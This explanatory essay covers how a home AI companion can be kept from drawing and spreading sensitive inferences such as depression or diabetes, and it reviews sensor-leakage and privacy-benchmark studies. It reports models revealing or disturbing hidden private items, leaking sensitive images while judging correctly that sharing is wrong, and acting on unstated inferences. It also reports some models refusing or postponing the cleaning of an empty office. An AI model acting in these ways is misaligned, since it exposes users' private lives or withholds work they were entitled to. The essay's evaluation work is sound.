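Speech is simpler to filter. The companion can transcribe the user's speech on the device and send only the text to the cloud, without her tone of voice. The general model would then miss sarcasm and urgency, and it could still draw conclusions from her words.

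### What a yes-or-no signal gives away

Processing data on the device and sending only the result is good practice, but the result can reveal more than it seems to. Paul, Bovero and colleagues measured how much in their 2026 paper, *Sensor Privacy as a Spectrum*. Eleven people wore motion sensors on their wrists and ankles and in a pocket while they walked, jogged, went up and down stairs, sat, stood and lay down. A small program reduced each sensor's data to a yes-or-no signal for whether the sensor was shaking. The researchers then trained models to identify which of the seven activities the person was doing from this signal.

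They distinguish two kinds of leakage. Statistical leakage is limited by how much information the output can carry. If all seven activities are equally common, someone guessing from a single yes-or-no answer can be right at most two times in seven, or 29 percent, by always naming one activity for "yes" and another for "no". Algorithmic leakage is what a model gains by exploiting patterns, especially order and timing. For example, walking produces a regular rhythm, while lying down produces a long run of "no".

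| What the attacker sees | Activities identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 14% |
| Yes-or-no signal, in short pieces in random order | 30–35% |
| Yes-or-no signal, in its original order | 56–67% |
| The same signal plus raw acceleration data | 92–97% |
| The same signal plus raw acceleration and rotation data | 97–99% |

Paul and colleagues treat 35 percent as the highest accuracy possible on the shuffled signal. They cite Fano's inequality, which limits accuracy based on how much information is available. But they measured 0.7 to 0.8 bits of information, which would allow an accuracy of nearly 60 percent under the inequality. The 35 percent is better read as the accuracy their models achieved.

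The crude signal also revealed about the same information wherever on the body the sensor was worn. When the researchers trained a model on one sensor position and tested it on others, accuracy fell only from 67.6 to 66.4 percent, compared with a drop from 98 to 78 percent with the raw data. An attacker who had never seen the companion's wristband could therefore train a model using a different device.

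The study covered everyday movements, not health states. A signal from the wrist revealed less about a separate set of 21 gestures, which were identified with 26 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Even so, a companion that sent "moving" or "still" to its maker every few seconds would reveal when and how often its user got up at night. The paper recommends breaking up long continuous sequences, for instance by summarizing the signal over short, irregular periods. The companion could go further and send only weekly totals, or send nothing until the user asks for a report.

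### Not computing the label, or refusing to state it

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its face-analysis service, along with estimates of age, gender and some other traits. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether inferences from faces are reliable across regions and groups. It kept the capability for limited accessibility uses, such as its Seeing AI app for blind people. Removing a detector works well because it leaves no score to leak or misuse, but it also prevents beneficial uses.

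A general model has no separate component for sensitive inferences that developers could remove, so they train the model to limit them. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which could process users' speech, describes training the model to refuse to draw conclusions that a voice can't support, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to answer cautiously about traits such as accent. This training raised the share of correct responses in OpenAI's test from 60 to 84 percent. But a model that declines to say a speaker is sad may still infer it and respond more gently.

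Companies also restrict what their customers may do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid inferring sensitive attributes by classifying people on their personal traits or biometric data. They also forbid inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, much as the EU's AI Act does. Anthropic's usage policy of June 2024 was stricter about emotions and forbade customers to build any emotion recognition system. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids users to infer private information about people, including their health, without the legal right to do so.

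These policies don't change what the models can do, and a supplier may not notice a violation inside a user's home. But they matter to the companion's maker, because a depression detector built on another company's model could break that company's terms even if the user has consented. The maker should check the current terms, get written permission for the detector, and check again whenever the terms change.

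### Not storing the conclusion, and barring other uses

If the companion has to draw a conclusion to help, it can discard it afterwards. For *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 450 people in the United States how a home robot should handle private information. Each read three of 50 short scenes. They mostly wanted the robot to keep only essential data, delete it after a set period, and share it only with the people it directly concerned. In scenes they rated 8 or higher for sensitivity on a 0–10 scale, they preferred immediate deletion.

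The detector needs weeks of data, so the companion can't delete everything immediately. It could delete each depression score once the user has seen it, but she would lose the history that might help her doctor.

A maker that keeps the score can still bar using it for other purposes. Apple's App Store rules, for example, forbid apps to use health and fitness data for advertising. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalize advertising in most countries, but it exempted topics such as health, religion and sexual orientation. To apply this exemption, Meta's software has to recognize that a conversation is about health. A request for sugar-free recipes might not count, although it can also point to an illness.

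A ban on certain uses of an inference is easier to keep if the system makes those uses difficult. The companion's maker could store depression scores separately from its customer records, encrypted with a key that its advertising software can't use, and log every access to them. It should not build an export function for insurers or employers, because once they have a score, the maker can't control what they do with it. This would deprive the maker of a source of income and the user of any discount an insurer might have offered.

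### Asking the user instead

The companion could also ask its user every Sunday how she has slept and felt. She would then know what she had disclosed, and the maker would not need a detector that is wrong about most of the people it flags. However, she might get tired of the questions or hide how she feels, and a depressed user may stop answering.

The questions should follow a fixed schedule. If the companion asks only when its depression score is high, anyone who hears the question can guess that the score is high.

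Who is listening also matters. In *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, Warin, Tang and colleagues surveyed 944 people in Germany and Singapore about what a smart speaker should say in different company. Participants were guarded in front of a boss regardless of how close they were to that person, but how guarded they were in front of friends depended on closeness. The companion can put its questions in the user's phone app so that it doesn't need to work out who is in the room.

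### When privacy gets in the way of the task

A maker might hope that a general model will work out for itself what to leave alone. Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, tested this with EAPrivacy, a benchmark of more than 400 scenarios in text form. They tested ten models, some with several levels of reasoning, for a total of 16 versions:

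- GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI
- Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google
- Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic
- Llama 3.3 70B from Meta
- two Qwen3 models from Alibaba

In one set of scenarios, the model learns that somebody has hidden an item, such as a surprise gift, and is then told to move everything from that spot. The paper's summary reports that models put the task ahead of a privacy request in up to 86 percent of cases. The detailed results are worse, with 71 to 98 percent of plans disturbing or revealing the item. The word "request" is misleading, because the models had to infer from the scene that someone wanted privacy, so the test measures tact more than obedience to stated requests.

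The form of a test can affect the result. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting violated privacy in 78 percent of cases when it had to write its own plan, but it was right every time when it only had to pick an acceptable action from three options. Guessing would have been right two times in three on the multiple-choice test.

In May 2026, a team with some of the same members published *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a harder test with images, video and sound. They tested 12 versions of models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite. In the part closest to EAPrivacy's hidden-gift scenario, the model watches someone hide an item and hears them say that it should stay private. Another person, who doesn't know this, then asks the model to move everything. The model must select every acceptable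 action from three options, one of which involves the private item.

Gemini 3.1 Pro selected exactly the right actions in 51 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. No other model tested on this part scored above 30 percent, though OpenAI's models were not tested on it. Gemini 3 Flash and the Doubao model selected all three actions more than half the time. Replacing the sound with a transcript made little difference for most models, so mishearing probably does not explain the failures. Newer models may do better, but their makers would have to provide evidence of it.

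Some models were also too cautious. When told to clean an empty office, several chose to knock first or postpone the job. If a test counted only privacy violations, an assistant could score well by doing nothing.

Language models give much more reassuring answers in surveys. Sullivan and colleagues asked their robot questions to ten models (o3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-32B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout). Most chose the privacy-protecting answer to every yes-or-no question, which matched about 87 percent of participants' answers but missed the participants who wanted something else. On questions with three or more options, agreement with participants was only 36 to 53 percent. A model's answers about what a robot should do are therefore weak evidence of how the model will act when someone gives it a task.

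### Changing only the sensitive cue

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MPCI-Bench*, measured the gap between judgment and action more directly. They built 1,026 pairs of cases, each placing the same photo in one situation where sharing it was appropriate and one where it was not. In the cases that simulated an agent at work, GPT-4o correctly judged whether sharing was appropriate 88.5 percent of the time. But when it had to complete the task itself, it leaked sensitive visual information in 90.4 percent of the cases where sharing was inappropriate, and sensitive text in 43.7 percent. GPT-4o also helped to write the cases and graded the results, so people need to check the exact figures.

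This benchmark uses the same picture in different situations. To find out whether an assistant acts on an inference it never mentions, the maker has to vary the cue within the same situation.

For the insulin pen, the maker would photograph a fridge with the pen next to the butter, then photograph it again with a marker pen of the same size in its place. The maker would give the companion each picture with the same request for a week's dinners and no memory of the other picture. A judge would then guess which menu came from which picture. If the insulin pen has no effect on the menus, the judge will be right about half the time. With about 200 pairs of menus, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a judge who is right 60 percent of the time.

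Suppose the companion never mentions diabetes in 200 pairs, but offers a low-sugar menu 130 times with the insulin pen and 50 times with the marker. It has followed the instruction not to mention health every time. But the pen has raised the share of low-sugar menus from 25 to 65 percent, so the companion is still acting on the inference.

The test also needs cases where the menu *should* change. If the user has told the companion that she has diabetes and asked it to plan for that, a menu that ignores it is a failure. The maker can test whether the companion stores information by running the request again the next day with no pen in either picture. If the menus still differ, the companion has kept something from the day before.

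For depression, an actor could record the same requests in a flat voice and a lively one. The maker would compare the companion's tone, the subjects it raises and anything it offers to sell in response to each recording. The maker should repeat the test with recordings of ordinary users, because actors may exaggerate.

If a restraint holds in all of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, the companion could still fail as often as once in 100 uses. If 10,000 users each ask for a menu once a week, that is up to 100 failures a week. The maker should run more trials for restraints whose failure would do serious harm, such as the ban on telling a relative.

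### Fixed rules or learned norms

The restraints described so far are all fixed rules, which are easy to test but treat everyone alike. One user may want the companion to notice her insulin pen and adjust the menu without being told, while another would be horrified. In the position paper that proposed penalizing an agent for its inferences, Zhang and colleagues argue that assistants should instead learn each user's privacy norms.

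In their proposal, the agent uses three kinds of feedback to learn how much each inference would bother the user in a given situation, and how much privacy she would trade for help. She can give instructions, such as never to look at the documents on her desk, or correct the agent after it has gone too far. The agent also interprets implicit cues, such as when she lowers her voice, shields an object or turns the robot away.

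Some evidence suggests that personal information helps. Sullivan and colleagues gave the models one participant's answers about one scene and that person's sensitivity ratings, then asked them to predict the person's other answers. On questions with several options, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 50 to 64 percent and o3's from 51 to 59 percent. Those answers came from a questionnaire, though, which is much easier to interpret than a lowered voice.

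The main difficulty is that the assistant has to observe people more closely to learn what they don't want it to observe. When a user lowers her voice, the assistant has a reason to listen more carefully. If it infers discomfort from her tone, it is doing emotion recognition as the EU defines it. An assistant that learns from corrections also has to overstep before it learns, and a user can't correct an inference she never finds out about.

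The position paper lists four other open problems. A norm learned in a home office may not apply when a guest arrives, feedback is often ambiguous, people who live together disagree, and norms change while old inferences remain in memory. The paper also warns that someone could train an agent to ignore ethical limits. A controlling partner, for instance, could teach the companion that reporting on his wife is normal.

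Learning each user's preferences may also be less necessary than it seems. Warin and colleagues found that people's preferences were better predicted by the situation, including the topic and who was present, than by their personal traits. A fixed rule such as "never discuss health aloud when someone else is in the room" covers much of that variation without profiling the user.

Another objection is that the proposal weighs privacy against usefulness, so the agent will draw the inference regardless of the user's norms if the expected benefit is large enough. The companion should therefore have limits that learning cannot loosen. Within those limits, it could remember her explicit instructions as short written rules that she can read and delete. It should not study her gestures and tone of voice to guess what else she might want.

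### A restraint plan for the companion

The plan below assumes the user has turned on the depression detector described in the consent form. A separate general model answers her questions and plans her meals.

| Point in the chain | Restraint | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The camera has a shutter that stays closed until she asks something that needs a picture; the microphone keeps only speech addressed to the companion | Test recordings contain guests' conversations, or pictures she did not ask for |
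| Filtering | The device covers medicines, documents and faces; the general model receives a transcript of her speech, without the sound | Covered objects remain recognizable, or sound files reach the cloud |
| Inference | Only the detector may infer depression, and it runs on the device; the general model gets neither its score nor the wristband data | The general model's replies differ between the flat and the lively voice |
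| Statement | Alerts appear only in her phone app, in a notification that names no illness | The companion raises her mood aloud, or a notification shows the result on a locked screen |
| Storage | The companion deletes each result after 90 days, or at once if she turns the detector off, along with any memory based on it | The companion still avoids a subject after the deletion |
| Other uses | Results stay out of the maker's customer records, and no export exists for advertisers, insurers or employers | The access log shows a request from any other system |
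| Asking | The app asks how she has been on a fixed day each week, whatever the score | She ignores most of the questions, or they start to follow the score |

The plan has drawbacks. Because the general model doesn't receive the score, the companion can't be gentler with the user when she is feeling low unless she tells it she is having a bad week. Running the detector on the device limits how large the detector can be and makes it harder for the maker to see how well it works, so the maker needs volunteers who agree to share their results.

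The maker should run the paired tests before launch and again whenever it replaces the general model, because a new model may detect cues that the old one missed. It should have someone outside the product team try to work out when users sleep and have visitors from the data that leave the device. It should also review complaints, especially from users who wonder how the companion knew something.

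Before launch, the maker should decide which results would make it switch the detector off, and who has the authority to do so. It should switch the detector off if even one depression score appears in the advertising system, or if a judge can reliably tell the paired replies apart. Users would lose very little while the maker fixes the problem, because the music, timers and recipes don't depend on the detector.
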